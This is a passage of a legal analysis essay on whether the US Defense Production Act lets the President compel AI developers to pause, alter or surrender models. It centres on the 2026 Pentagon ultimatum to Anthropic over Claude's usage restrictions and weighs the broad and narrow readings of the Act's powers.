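# The Defense Production Act and AI developers: what the President could compel in a national emergency

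## The Defense Production Act and what remains of it

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is a United States federal law that lets the President direct and finance private industry for the national defense. It allows the government to put its orders ahead of a company's other business, allocate goods and services, demand information, and lend or spend money to expand production. Presidents have used it for weapons, ventilators and infant formula. It is an open question whether a President could also use it to make an AI company stop work on a system, change it or give it up. No court has ruled on a compulsory order to an AI developer under the Act.

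### From seven titles to three

The Act became law on September 8, 1950, less than three months after the Korean War began. Congress modeled it on the First and Second War Powers Acts of 1941 and 1942, according to Neenan and Nicastro's *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (2023), a Congressional Research Service history. The second act had let the President put military contracts ahead of private deliveries, make companies accept those contracts, and allocate materials and facilities. Much of this authority lapsed after 1945, and the Truman administration wanted it back for the war in Korea.

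The 1950 version had seven titles:

- Title I: putting defense orders first and allocating materials and facilities
- Title II: requisitioning property
- Title III: loans and purchases to increase production
- Title IV: controls on prices and wages
- Title V: settling labor disputes
- Title VI: limits on credit for consumers and real estate
- Title VII: general provisions

Together they were enough to run a war economy. Because the bill was so broad, congressional leaders sent it to the banking committees, whose successors still oversee the Act. Congress let Titles II, IV, V and VI, including the requisition power, lapse in 1953, and the U.S. Code (2023) records their formal repeal in 2009.

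Title I contains the Act's compulsory powers, which section 101(a), codified in *Priority in contracts and orders*, gives to the President. The President can issue a priority order, which contractors also call a rated order, to make a company accept a contract and perform it ahead of its other work. The President must deem the contract "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" and find the company capable of performing it. Employment contracts are exempt. The President can also issue an allocation order to direct where materials, services and facilities go, "in such manner, upon such conditions, and to such extent" as the President considers necessary for the national defense. The government does not have to be the buyer.

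Most Title I orders are routine defense purchases. The Commerce Department runs the main set of rules, the Defense Priorities and Allocations System (DPAS). Under these rules, agencies put a priority rating and a delivery date on a purchase order. *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* (Levin 2025), testimony to a House subcommittee, also lists civilian uses. After the 2017 hurricanes, the Federal Emergency Management Agency issued 515 rated orders and contracts in about three months for work such as housing and electrical repair. In April 2020, the Department of Health and Human Services used Title I for a $489.4 million contract for General Motors to build 30,000 ventilators.

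Under Title III, the President can make or guarantee loans, buy goods or promise to buy them, and install equipment in private plants. Congress put roughly $952 million into the fund that pays for this between fiscal years 2010 and 2019, by Levin's count, and at least $4.4 billion between 2020 and 2025.

Title VII contains the Act's definitions and a sunset clause, under which most of the Act expires on a set date unless Congress extends it. It also contains two powers that matter for AI. Section 705 lets the President obtain information from companies, by subpoena if necessary. Section 708 lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among companies and gives those companies a defense against antitrust suits. In a June 2026 determination (Federal Register, 2026), President Trump delegated the power to set up such agreements to the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the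 Secretary of Defense.

### What counts as national defense

The major powers all depend on the term "national defense", which Congress has defined to cover much more than the armed forces. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, it means "programs for military and energy production or construction", military or critical infrastructure assistance to foreign nations, homeland security, stockpiling, space, and "any directly related activity". It includes protecting and restoring critical infrastructure, as well as emergency preparedness under Title VI of the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster law.

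Congress built up this list over half a century. It added construction, military aid to foreign nations and stockpiling in 1953, and space in 1970. In 1994 it added emergency preparedness, which is why a hurricane can now justify a rated order. It added critical infrastructure in 2003 and homeland security in 2009, along with critical infrastructure aid to foreign nations that same year.

An AI order with no military program behind it would probably rest on one of the later additions. Homeland security is the weaker support, because the four kinds of effort that Congress listed under it all concern terrorism: preventing attacks, reducing vulnerability to them, limiting the damage and recovering. The word "includes" does leave room for others. Critical infrastructure is broader. It means "any systems and assets, whether physical or cyber-based", whose loss or degradation would have a debilitating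 impact on national security, including economic security and public health or safety. A power grid plausibly qualifies. The definition does not settle whether an AI model could qualify too, or whether restraining a dangerous model would count as protecting the grid.

Critics think the Act's definition of "national defense" is already too broad. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, objects that administrations of both parties subsidize favored industries under an "ever-expanding definition of national defense". The statutory definition did expand between 1953 and 2009. Its wording has not changed since then, but administrations have applied it more broadly. The Biden administration used Title I during the infant formula shortage of 2022 and Title III for clean energy. A pending House bill, H.R. 7688, would expand the definition to emphasize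 public health events, according to the Congressional Research Service's overview of the bill, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

In a declaration of policy that it rewrote in 2009, Congress also described the Act's powers as a means to "maintain and enhance the domestic industrial base". The same declaration lists, among the needs of preparedness, "the diversion of certain materials and facilities from ordinary use" when the government cannot otherwise meet defense needs in time. In a dispute over the Act's scope, an AI company would cite the first passage and the government would cite the second.

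### Who gives the orders

Congress gave the Act's powers to the President, who delegates most of them to departments. *Executive Order 13603*, which President Obama signed on March 16, 2012, sets out the standing delegations. *Adjusting Certain Delegations* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Covington, describes the order as the government's operating manual for the Act.

Obama divided authority under Title I among six Secretaries by subject. Agriculture has food, Energy has energy, Health and Human Services has health resources, Transportation has civil transportation, and Defense has water. Commerce has "all other materials, services, and facilities". The list doesn't mention AI, so chips, data centers and models fall under Commerce, if the Act covers them.

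Commerce cannot use Title I on its own initiative, however. Under section 202 of the order, a department may use Title I only to support a program that the responsible Secretary has determined in writing to be "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense." The Secretary of Defense makes that determination for military and space programs, the Secretary of Energy for energy programs, and the Secretary of Homeland Security for everything else. If the Pentagon wanted an AI company to serve it ahead of other customers, the Secretary of Defense would approve the program in writing, and the Pentagon would then place a rated order under DPAS with authority from Commerce. For an AI-driven threat to civilian infrastructure, the determination would more likely come from Homeland Security.

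These steps bind the departments far more than they bind the President. Obama's order states that it creates no right that a private party can enforce, and any President can rewrite it by another order. Trump did so in effect on March 18, 2020, when he gave the Department of Health and Human Services the Title I power over COVID-19 supplies "notwithstanding" the 2012 arrangement. Obama's order had also let agency heads make the determinations that precede Title III purchases, but in 2014 Congress required the President to make them personally.

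Trump amended the order twice in 2026, both times over energy. The March 13 amendment, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act* (2026), let the Secretary of Energy share Commerce's special power to maximize domestic energy supplies. It also clarified that, under Trump's 2025 energy emergency order, agency heads can use powers already delegated to them without first taking a recommendation to the President. The September 8 amendment, published by the White House as *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act* (2026), lets the Secretary of the Interior use the energy powers independently of the Secretary of Energy.

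Interior had its own procedures ready within three months. Headwaters Wire's *Interior issues interim rule setting Defense Production Act energy priority procedures* (2026) describes an interim rule that adopts the Energy Department's regulations with revisions and makes willful violations a crime. Neither amendment changes Commerce's power over everything else. They matter for AI mostly for a practical reason, which is that a President can equip a new department to issue compulsory orders in about three months.

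### What a declared emergency changes

The President does not have to declare a national emergency to issue a priority or allocation order. Section 101(a) contains no such condition, and in section 101(d) Congress told the departments to write rules for using Title I "under both emergency and nonemergency conditions". H.R. 7688, which the House Financial Services Committee approved by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026, would limit Title I to national emergencies that the President has declared, disasters under the Stafford Act and public health emergencies. That change would make little sense if the law already required a declaration.

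Section 101(b) requires a special finding only when the President wants to "control the general distribution of any material in the civilian market". The Congressional Research Service overview treats the finding as a condition on any use of Title I, which is broader than the text. The requirement dates from the early 1950s, when Congress was winding down civilian controls while keeping those for defense production. Trump made the finding in March 2020 for ventilators, protective equipment and other health resources, and gave the health department control over their distribution to civilians. An order deciding which companies in the country could buy AI chips might require the finding, but a rated order for one government contract with an AI company would not require it.

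A declaration matters more under Title III. In the U.S. Code, the title's sections on guarantees, loans and purchases come in that order, directly after *Modernization of small business suppliers*.

| Power | Finding required | Effect of a declared national emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Priority order, section 101(a)(1) | The President deems the contract necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense and finds the company capable of performing it | None |
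| Allocation order, section 101(a)(2) | The President deems it necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense | None |
| Control of a material's general distribution in the civilian market, section 101(b) | The material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense, and meeting defense needs any other way would cause significant dislocation and appreciable hardship | None: the finding still applies |
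| Loan guarantee, section 301 | Seven determinations, among them that the borrower cannot get credit on reasonable terms | The determinations fall away, and the President may waive the notice to Congress and 30-day wait for totals above $50 million |
| Loan, section 302 | Private financing is unavailable on reasonable terms | Five further determinations apply; the emergency is also one ground for waiving the $50 million notice and wait |
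| Purchase or purchase commitment, section 303 | Three written determinations by the President; notice to Congress; an act of Congress for totals above $50 million | The President may waive all of these |
| Information demand, section 705 | The information is necessary or appropriate to enforcing or administering the Act | None |

The entry for loans seems reversed, but it follows the statute's wording, which may be a drafting error. Congress required the determinations for guarantees "except during" an emergency, but required them for loans "during periods of" one.

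It is unclear whether waiving the requirements for large loans takes both a declared emergency and a presidential determination that a specific loan is necessary to avert a severe shortfall. Congress joined these two grounds with "and", but used "or" in the matching clause for guarantees. Trump's COVID-19 order of March 27, 2020 fits the stricter reading, that both are needed. He waived outright the requirements for guarantees and purchases for the length of the emergency, but for loans he told two departments to bring him proposed determinations on specific loans.

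A declaration does not supply the money either. Loans and guarantees need an appropriations act in advance, and in 2020 Congress had to pass a statute to lift that condition for two years. For purchases, the President can get the same waiver that a declaration would provide by personally determining that a shortfall would severely impair national defense capability. Declaring an AI emergency would therefore give the President some freedom to spend under Title III but no new power to command under Title I.

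### What an order to an AI developer would act on

Frontier developers, such as the American companies Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Training requires compute, meaning specialized chips that run by the tens of thousands or more in large data centers. Some developers own their data centers, but many rent capacity from cloud companies, so an order about chips might apply to the cloud company rather than the developer.

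In training, the company runs huge quantities of text, images and other data through the model. Over weeks or months, software gradually adjusts the numbers inside the model until it predicts the data well. The company then trains the model further, rewarding it for useful answers and finished tasks and teaching it to refuse certain requests. The company also sets limits outside the model, through software filters and the contracts that customers accept.

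All this produces the weights, the learned numbers that make up the finished model, which are stored as a computer file. Anyone who copies the file and has enough chips can run the model without the company's help, and can often remove its refusals with some more training. Some developers, including several in China, publish their weights, but the leading American companies keep those of their best models secret.

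Customers of those companies pay for access and never receive the file. They use an app or connect their own software over the internet, and the model runs on chips that the developer controls or rents. The developer can change the model, restrict a use or cut off a customer at any time.

An order might therefore concern hardware, a training run in progress, a file or a paid service, and the Act may treat each of these differently. The government would have less power over the staff, because Congress excluded employment contracts from the priority power and the engineers who know how to train and run the model can resign.

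A President who wanted more than reports from such a company could ask it to pause by halting a training run, holding back a release or withdrawing a model already on sale. The President could also demand that the company redirect its work, either by serving the government first or by serving it on terms the company had refused, such as uses that its own policies forbid. A demand to hand over would require the company to give the government its model weights, and the company could then no longer restrict their use or take them back.

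## The case for a broad reading of the President's power

On the broad reading, the Act lets the President decide what an AI company must supply to the government and on what terms. Legal scholars have discussed that possibility since at least 2021. It became a practical question in February 2026, when the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its Claude models without restriction.

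### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the undisputed facts in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its public one. By January 2026 it permitted offensive cyber operations, for example, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Those prohibitions were purely contractual. Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical way to enforce the policy.

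In fall 2025 the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for giving its staff access to AI models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then made the demand general policy. In the January 9 AI strategy memorandum of the Department of War (2026), he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI services contract within 180 days, by early July.

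In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different reason for each refusal. He objected to autonomous weapons mostly because he considered current models too unreliable to power them, though he accepted that weapons that select and engage targets with no human involved might one day prove critical to national defense. He objected to surveillance because the law had not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life. A promise to stay within the law would therefore not have met Anthropic's concern.

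Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reports that Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, along with the deputy secretary, two under secretaries and the Pentagon's top lawyer. According to an Anthropic executive, whose account the government did not dispute in court, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. Anthropic had until 5:00 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies. Or the Pentagon might invoke the Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions.

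It is unclear what such an order would have required. The court record describes an order to provide the service without the restrictions, which could have meant changing only the contract. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) cites people who described a threat to use the software even if the company did not agree. A senior defense official told Axios that the idea was to make Anthropic adapt the model itself to the Pentagon's needs, with no safeguards. That might have meant retraining Claude, which is harder to justify under the Act.

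Amodei refused publicly on February 26. Anthropic said the Pentagon's new contract language made "virtually no progress" on the two uses, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. At 3:47 p.m. on Friday, before the deadline passed, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. The formal designation followed on March 3.

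The Pentagon never issued an order under the Act. The later lawsuits concerned the designation, which Hegseth had made under two laws. A federal judge struck down the designation under one of them in August 2026, and an appeals court upheld it under the other by two votes to one in September, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

### The argument from section 101(a)

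If Hegseth had carried out the threat, the government's lawyers would have relied on section 101(a), which contains the priority and allocation powers. They would have had to show that the order served a defense purpose, that the President could compel the company, and that his authority covered the terms.

The Act's purpose requirement is easy to meet. Congress gave the President power over contracts that the President "deems necessary or appropriate" to promote the national defense. The word "deems" makes the President's judgment the test and leaves a court little to second-guess, and "appropriate" is a lower standard than "necessary". Because the Pentagon was the buyer, the government would not have needed the newer and more contestable parts of the definition of national defense, such as critical infrastructure.

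The President can require "acceptance and performance" from anyone found capable of doing the work, and Anthropic was already doing it. On the broad reading, "acceptance" covers a contract that the company has turned down. The wording leaves some doubt, as James Baker, a law professor and former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, notes in *A DPA for the 21st Century* (2021), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The same sentence in the Act refers to performance "under" contracts, which could imply that a contract must already exist. But Obama's 2012 order delegates a power to require companies to accept contracts, and Baker infers from their websites that the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency take the same view.

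The dispute with Anthropic was about contract terms, and the government's best textual support on that point is the phrase "upon such conditions" in the allocation power. The day after the ultimatum, Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, set out how the government might use that phrase. Claude without the usage policy is the same model, with the same weights and capabilities, under a different contract. The President could therefore demand it under the priority power as an existing product on new terms, or allocate it on the condition that the military may use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic could reply that its restrictions are part of the service it sells, and that it offers nobody an unrestricted Claude.

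Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thought the breadth of the allocation language arguably favored the government on this point, though his support extended only to changing the contract. He also quoted Charlie Bullock, who had earlier analyzed how the Act applies to AI, as saying that neither side's argument was "a slam dunk".

Section 707 also supports the broad reading. Under it, a company that complies with an order is not liable for resulting damages or penalties, even if a court later finds the order invalid. Baker reads this as protection for a company that breaks a commercial contract to perform a government one. Congress evidently expected orders under the Act to override private contracts. That makes it easier to argue that the government can also rewrite its own contract with a supplier, though this is a further claim.

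Supporters of a broad reading can also appeal to the Act's purpose. Congress wrote it in wartime for emergencies that nobody could foresee, which is why it refers to "materials, services, and facilities" rather than steel or aluminum. Presidents have since applied it to hurricanes and a pandemic. In 2020, General Motors and Ford worked with medical companies to produce ventilators, which neither carmaker ordinarily made. Baker acknowledges that the drafters had steel and tanks in mind, but concludes that the Act "has broad scope and applies to the constellation of technologies known as AI."

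The Act's history of renewal also supports a broad reading. By 2021, Congress had reauthorized the Act 53 times, by Baker's count, and had repeatedly expanded its definition of national defense. Each renewal was a chance to narrow the President's powers if legislators thought them too broad, and Congress did narrow them in 1953, when it let the requisition power lapse.

The renewals are weaker evidence for a broad reading than they look. Congress renewed the Act 53 times in about 70 years, or roughly once every 16 months, although Baker describes the sunset clause as generally running for five years. Many of the renewals must therefore have been short extensions, and a vote to keep the Act alive for a few more months is little evidence of how far Congress thought the President could go. Congress also had little practice to approve. Baker believes that the executive branch had not used the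 allocation power since the Korean War, apart from designating airliners for a reserve fleet. Rozenshtein counts the redirection of medical supplies during the pandemic as a use of the Act's broader powers, but sending masks and test kits to different customers is not the same as dictating what a supplier's contract may say.

### What Baker and LawAI thought the Act could do

Baker's paper is the fullest early case for using the Act on AI. Baker mainly wanted the government to have enough chips, data and skilled people for national security. In *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* (2024), the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organization, instead examined whether the government could track and license the hardware, training and release of advanced AI models without a new law.

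| Part of the Act | Baker | LawAI |
|---|---|---|
| Title I, priority orders | Put government needs first for cloud computing and chip production; support academic programs that train AI specialists | Put government needs first for cloud computing and chips; order companies without a license to do other work before developing dangerous models |
| Title I, allocation orders | Secure enough general-purpose chip capacity for national security | Give scarce chips only to companies that meet licensing requirements |
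| Title I, energy powers | Direct electricity to server farms | Not discussed |
| Title III | Pay for a domestic source of advanced chipmaking machines; guarantee purchases of labeled data for military and intelligence uses | Fund AI hardware and data, with tracking or licensing conditions in the contracts |
| Section 705, information | Follow AI research and forecast breakthroughs | Track AI hardware and the training of models |
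| Section 708, voluntary agreements | Coordinate government and industry after a breakthrough | Let developers share safety information, adopt common standards, or agree to pause or pace the growth of training runs |
| Hiring provisions | Bring in outside experts, including unpaid ones and a reserve of executives | Recruit AI researchers and engineers for government roles |

LawAI's licensing idea is the boldest entry in the table. The Commerce Department would set requirements for developers, then use the allocation power to send chips only to those that met them, or the priority power to keep the others busy with different work. The Act doesn't mention licenses, so the scheme would depend entirely on control over supplies and schedules. LawAI called this regime "limited and partial" and said it would be an unprecedentedly aggressive use of Title I that was unlikely to happen.

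LawAI covered legal authorities in order of likely relevance and put the Act first. It named the Act as one of five that looked particularly promising, partly because the Biden administration was already using it to make developers report on their training runs. The other four were export controls, emergency economic powers, conditions on federal funding and consumer protection law. But LawAI ranked the laws by how useful each might be, and declined to estimate whether any particular use would survive in court. Its short answer was that existing law could not support a full oversight regime.

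LawAI took a side on one legal point. Critics of the Biden reporting order had argued that the Act is about production, not restriction, and LawAI called that argument legally dubious. It also cited the federal committee that coordinates use of the Act, whose guidance says agencies can use Title I to protect against terrorism, cyberattacks, pandemics and catastrophic disasters. Some researchers expect advanced AI to contribute to all four. But LawAI conceded that the government had used the priority power during the pandemic in the traditional way, to increase production.

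Baker was also cautious, and thought the allocation power was better kept for an emergency such as a war or another country gaining a decisive security advantage through an AI breakthrough. Baker called the power's wording "broad, if not breathtaking" and suspected that this breadth might make Presidents hesitate to use it. Baker recommended that officials ask the Justice Department how far the power extends and that Congress clarify it before a crisis.

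Both works therefore support the claim that the Act applies to AI companies. They offer less support for what Hegseth threatened to do, because none of their examples involves making a developer drop its own limits on how a customer uses its model. Baker's examples are about supplying the government, and LawAI's are about supervising dangerous development.

### The Act as leverage

A President may not need to issue an order. Baker observed that "sometimes the availability of potential authority is sufficient leverage" for the government to get its way through consultation. A company that might receive an order has to weigh the deal on offer against the terms the government could impose, the cost of a lawsuit, and the risk of prosecution if it disobeys, since the Act carries criminal penalties. Even a power of doubtful scope gives the government leverage, because the company cannot be sure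 that a court would side with it.

Baker's example was vaccine production in early 2021. Joe Biden had promised as a candidate to make full use of the Act, and companies expected him to. Once in office, his administration consulted manufacturers and used priority ratings to send materials where vaccine makers needed them. It apparently got most of what it wanted without using the stronger allocation power, which it kept in reserve. Because the administration did use priority ratings, the example does not show that the Act works when the government leaves it unused.

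Rozenshtein applied the same reasoning to Anthropic, arguing that Hegseth did not have to win in court as long as the threat was credible enough to change the company's behavior. The pressure seemed considerable at the time, since other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work as well.

The threat to invoke the Act failed on the two disputed uses. Anthropic had made its main concessions in earlier negotiations, before anyone is known to have threatened it with the Act, and two days after the meeting it refused to make the rest. Talks continued, and on March 4, the day after the formal designation, the Pentagon's lead negotiator, Emil Michael, sent Amodei revised contract language and wrote that the two sides were "very close". But by then the government had carried out a different threat,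 so any late movement is hard to credit to the Act. The agreements with other developers are also poor evidence that the threat worked, because the ones Rozenshtein mentioned came before the ultimatum.

One explanation is that Anthropic objected on principle. Vaccine manufacturers wanted the same thing as the Biden administration, which used the Act to settle who got materials first. Leverage works on a company that would rather compromise than fight, but Anthropic was prepared to fight because it believed the two uses were wrong or unsafe. It preferred losing the contract to allowing them, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

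Hegseth also weakened the threat to use the Act by pairing it with another. An order under the Act would have treated Claude as essential to national defense, while the designation treated its developer as a danger to national security. Amodei called the two threats "inherently contradictory", and in August the US District Court for the Northern District of California cited the threat to use the Act as evidence that the designation was not sincere. The Pentagon could partly reconcile the two positions by saying that it needed Claude but could not depend on a supplier that kept a say over its use. A defense official had told Axios before the meeting that "we need them and we need them now", and Claude was then the only model in the military's classified systems. But a government that relies on a model this heavily has good reason to compel service and little reason to ban it. By preparing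 to do either, the Pentagon made it harder to believe that it would insist on having Claude.

The administration's reasons for choosing the designation are not public. For a government that wanted to punish the company, the designation had practical advantages: Hegseth could announce it at once, and it required no cooperation from Anthropic's engineers. An order under the Act would have opened section 101(a) to an immediate test in court. If the government had lost, future Presidents would no longer have had the benefit of the doubt that makes the threat of such an order useful.

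Trump still threatened compulsion in his February 27 post, warning Anthropic to be helpful during the phase-out or face the "Full Power of the Presidency", with civil and criminal consequences. He named no statute. Title I would have suited this demand better than it suited Hegseth's, because the government would have needed only the service it already had, on terms Anthropic already accepted. But there was nothing to compel, because Amodei had offered the day before to keep the models available for as long as the Pentagon required them.

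Using the Act as a threat also puts its political support at risk. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026), Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that turning the Act against American companies would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it. Republicans had also complained of overreach when Biden used the Act only to collect information from AI developers. The broad reading relies on the Act's renewals as a sign of approval, but a President who uses the Act to threaten unwilling companies gives both parties a reason to narrow it at the next renewal.

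## The case for a narrow reading

On the narrow reading, the Act helps the government obtain goods and services for national defense but does not let it control how companies build AI or how people use it. For example, the Pentagon could require Anthropic to fill its orders first, but it could not use the Act to redesign Claude or set rules for the whole industry. Supporters base this reading on the Act's purpose, its structure and how presidents have used it.

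### The argument from purpose

Congress wrote the Act in 1950 to deal with wartime shortages. According to an explanation from that time, quoted in Schadlow's *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*, the law would give defense orders top priority and get manufacturers the steel, aluminum and copper they needed to fill them.

*Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025), a paper for the free-market Mercatus Center, offers the fullest narrow reading. Mehra starts from the Act's declaration of policy, in which Congress spoke of ensuring "the adequacy of productive capacity and supply". The steps Congress had in mind include buying from reliable domestic sources, stockpiling materials and developing substitutes. Mehra concludes that the President may use the Act only to make critical goods and services available for defense, and that every order needs a concrete link, or "nexus", to that aim.

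Mehra uses the nexus requirement to answer supporters of a broad reading, who take the word "deems" to mean that the President's own judgment is enough. A federal appeals court considered similar wording in *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, a case about an order President Clinton issued under a procurement law. As Mehra reads the decision, the court still expected the President to show a clear link between the order and the law's purpose.

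But a law's purpose does not determine how much force the government may use to achieve it. The explanation Schadlow quotes also mentions powers to prevent hoarding and cut production, so from the start the government could do more than place orders. Farber (2026) writes in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?* that the Act "seems to contemplate fairly heavy-handed economic control", as one would expect of a wartime law.

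### The argument from practice

In daily use, Title I mostly serves to move defense orders ahead of a supplier's other orders. The Defense Department puts its ordinary rating, DO, on about 300,000 contracts a year, according to Baker. A higher rating, DX, takes precedence over DO and requires approval from the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense. Under either rating, the supplier usually delivers a product it already makes, but sooner than it otherwise would.

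The government has used the allocation power much less. During the Korean War it used the power to divide aluminum, copper and other materials between military and civilian production, as Rozenshtein recounts, but it has hardly done so since. Courts have said little about either power. Baker found that most of the leading cases on the Act date from the 1950s, apart from those on foreign investment.

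Supporters of the narrow reading argue that if Congress had given presidents the power to dictate the terms and design of private products, one of them would probably have used it during seventy years of wars and disasters. The Supreme Court has also become wary of executive branch claims to vast new powers under old statutes.

The pandemic weakens the argument, because Trump invoked the allocation power over medical supplies. Spoehr (2020), in *Defense Production Act*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, said the administration was right to use the Act. Only six months earlier, Watkins and Spoehr (2019), in a Heritage report, had criticized its use after the 2017 hurricanes, saying it "was not structured to be a rescue tool in times of humanitarian need". A pandemic may threaten the nation more than a hurricane does, but views about the Act's proper limits can clearly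 shift in a crisis.

The long disuse also has a more ordinary explanation. Dodge (2024), in a paper for Vanderbilt University, blames most agencies for failing to use the Act effectively. American Affairs' *Economic Security Is National Security* similarly describes a law that the government rarely used outside the Defense Department until Trump and Biden turned to it. An agency may leave a power unused because it lacks the staff or the need, without doubting that the power exists. The record therefore shows that an order to redesign an AI model would be new, which might make a court suspicious, but not that it would be illegal.

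### The argument from structure

Congress also attached different conditions to different powers. For example, it required findings for controlling civilian distribution and for purchases under Title III, and three presidential findings for using the energy power in section 101(c). If the President could achieve the same results through the general words of section 101(a), those conditions would be easy to avoid.

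Congress's decision to let some of the Act's titles lapse in 1953 supports the same conclusion, because it took away much of the President's control over how companies operated. The U.S. Army War College writes in a history of the Act that amendments have limited the President's ability to "broadly intervene and manage the US economy". On the narrow reading, an order dictating a model's design would restore some of that control without a vote in Congress.

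The government could use the same structure to argue the opposite. Congress knew how to require specific findings, yet it required much less for ordinary orders under section 101(a). Title III can pay for capacity that does not exist yet, but that does not limit Title I to existing products, because Title I applies to companies that the President finds capable of doing the work. The structural argument is more persuasive against an order that resembles a power Congress dropped, such as seizing property, than against a rated order for a service.

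### The critics of the 2023 reporting order

The narrow reading became prominent in AI policy after President Biden's October 2023 executive order, which used the Act to make developers report on their most powerful models. Republicans and free-market groups called the order an overreach.

The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* argued that Congress in the 1950s almost certainly did not intend to give the President "control or licensing power over nascent technologies". The group saw reporting as the start of a "backdoor licensing regime" that would discourage investment and competition. It also thought the link between AI and national defense was weak, and pointed out that no one had yet claimed a $5 million prize for a model that could match a Math Olympiad gold medalist.

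Recent events have badly weakened that last argument. Two Chinese companies announced perfect scores on the 2026 Olympiad, as AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026). The American military has also used Claude to identify and prioritize targets in Iran, according to press reports cited by Warren (2026) in a letter to Hegseth. These developments don't affect the group's view of what Congress intended, because that view does not depend on how capable the models are.

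Mehra objected that the harms Biden's order cited, such as fraud, discrimination, disinformation and the displacement of workers, were mostly too far from national defense. Mehra also argued that the Act deals with shortages and that AI was not in short supply, since the market had produced more than $214 billion in revenue in the year after the order.

Mehra would still allow the President considerable power over AI for a military purpose. One of Mehra's examples of a lawful order would require developers to "evaluate and train their AI models" to counter hostile uses, such as cyberattacks on defense networks. Such an order would govern how developers build AI. Mehra's test depends on an order's purpose and puts few limits on how deeply the order may reach into a company's work. Hegseth wanted Claude for the military's own use, so his demand would probably meet the nexus requirement more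 easily than Biden's reporting duties did.

Anthropic could get more help from Mehra's treatment of substitutes. Mehra accepts the use of the Act for COVID-19 vaccines, because they had no substitute, but rejects its use for infant formula and meatpacking, because people could buy other brands or other food. Two days after the ultimatum, Senator Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, made a similar point about Anthropic, according to Axios' *Congress rips Pentagon over "sophomoric" Anthropic fight* (2026): "There are other sources." But no other model was then running in the military's classified systems, so the Pentagon could have replied that it had no immediate substitute.

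### The critics of 2026

Some critics of the Pentagon's ultimatum had no general objection to a powerful Act. Democrats Warren and Kim wanted "a strong DPA" for competition with China, but they argued in *Warren, Kim Statement on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA* that Congress had passed the Act to mobilize the country's resources in emergencies, not to "extort American companies" that refused to help the Pentagon carry out surveillance or build "killer robots".

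In her letter of March 23, Warren added that Title I was not meant for retaliation and that the Pentagon could have ended the contract instead. She asked whether it had prepared any determination or legal memorandum on using the Act against a frontier developer. She described Title I as a power for national emergencies, but the statute is broader and requires no declared emergency. The senators objected mostly to Hegseth's motive and the uses he wanted, and their objection would not rule out every compulsory order to an AI company.

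Libertarians objected to the compulsion itself. Reason's *Pentagon to Anthropic* (2026) called ending the contract a disappointing but acceptable response, and said that forcing the company to comply went well beyond that response. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute called the threat an overstep by the executive branch and warned about the signal that blacklisting Anthropic would send to other companies.

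Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026) argued in *The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat*, a commentary for the law firm Jones Walker, that making a company provide a product was one thing but making it remove safety features was "quite another". Developers train many of those features into the model, so removing them would produce a different system whose behavior might be unpredictable. This is a good argument against forced retraining, but a weaker one against a demand to change only the contract, where Anthropic had put its two prohibitions.

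By October 2026 the Cato Institute was making a wider complaint, with Grabow arguing that a law for mobilizing industry in wartime had become a "general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention". Grabow's main concern was Title III subsidies for favored industries. In 2019 Watkins and Spoehr had also wanted to confine the Act to strict national defense, but they praised Title I for getting the military body armor and armor plate on time. Readers who share those concerns could oppose a clean-energy subsidy and still support a compulsory order for a military AI service.

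Much of this criticism is about what the law should be. The National Taxpayers Union urged Congress to define the Act's uses more narrowly, and quoted Phil Gramm, a former Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, who called the Act "the most powerful and potentially dangerous American law". People who ask for a narrower definition evidently fear that the current text already gives the President a great deal of power.

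### Can a supplier be both essential and a risk?

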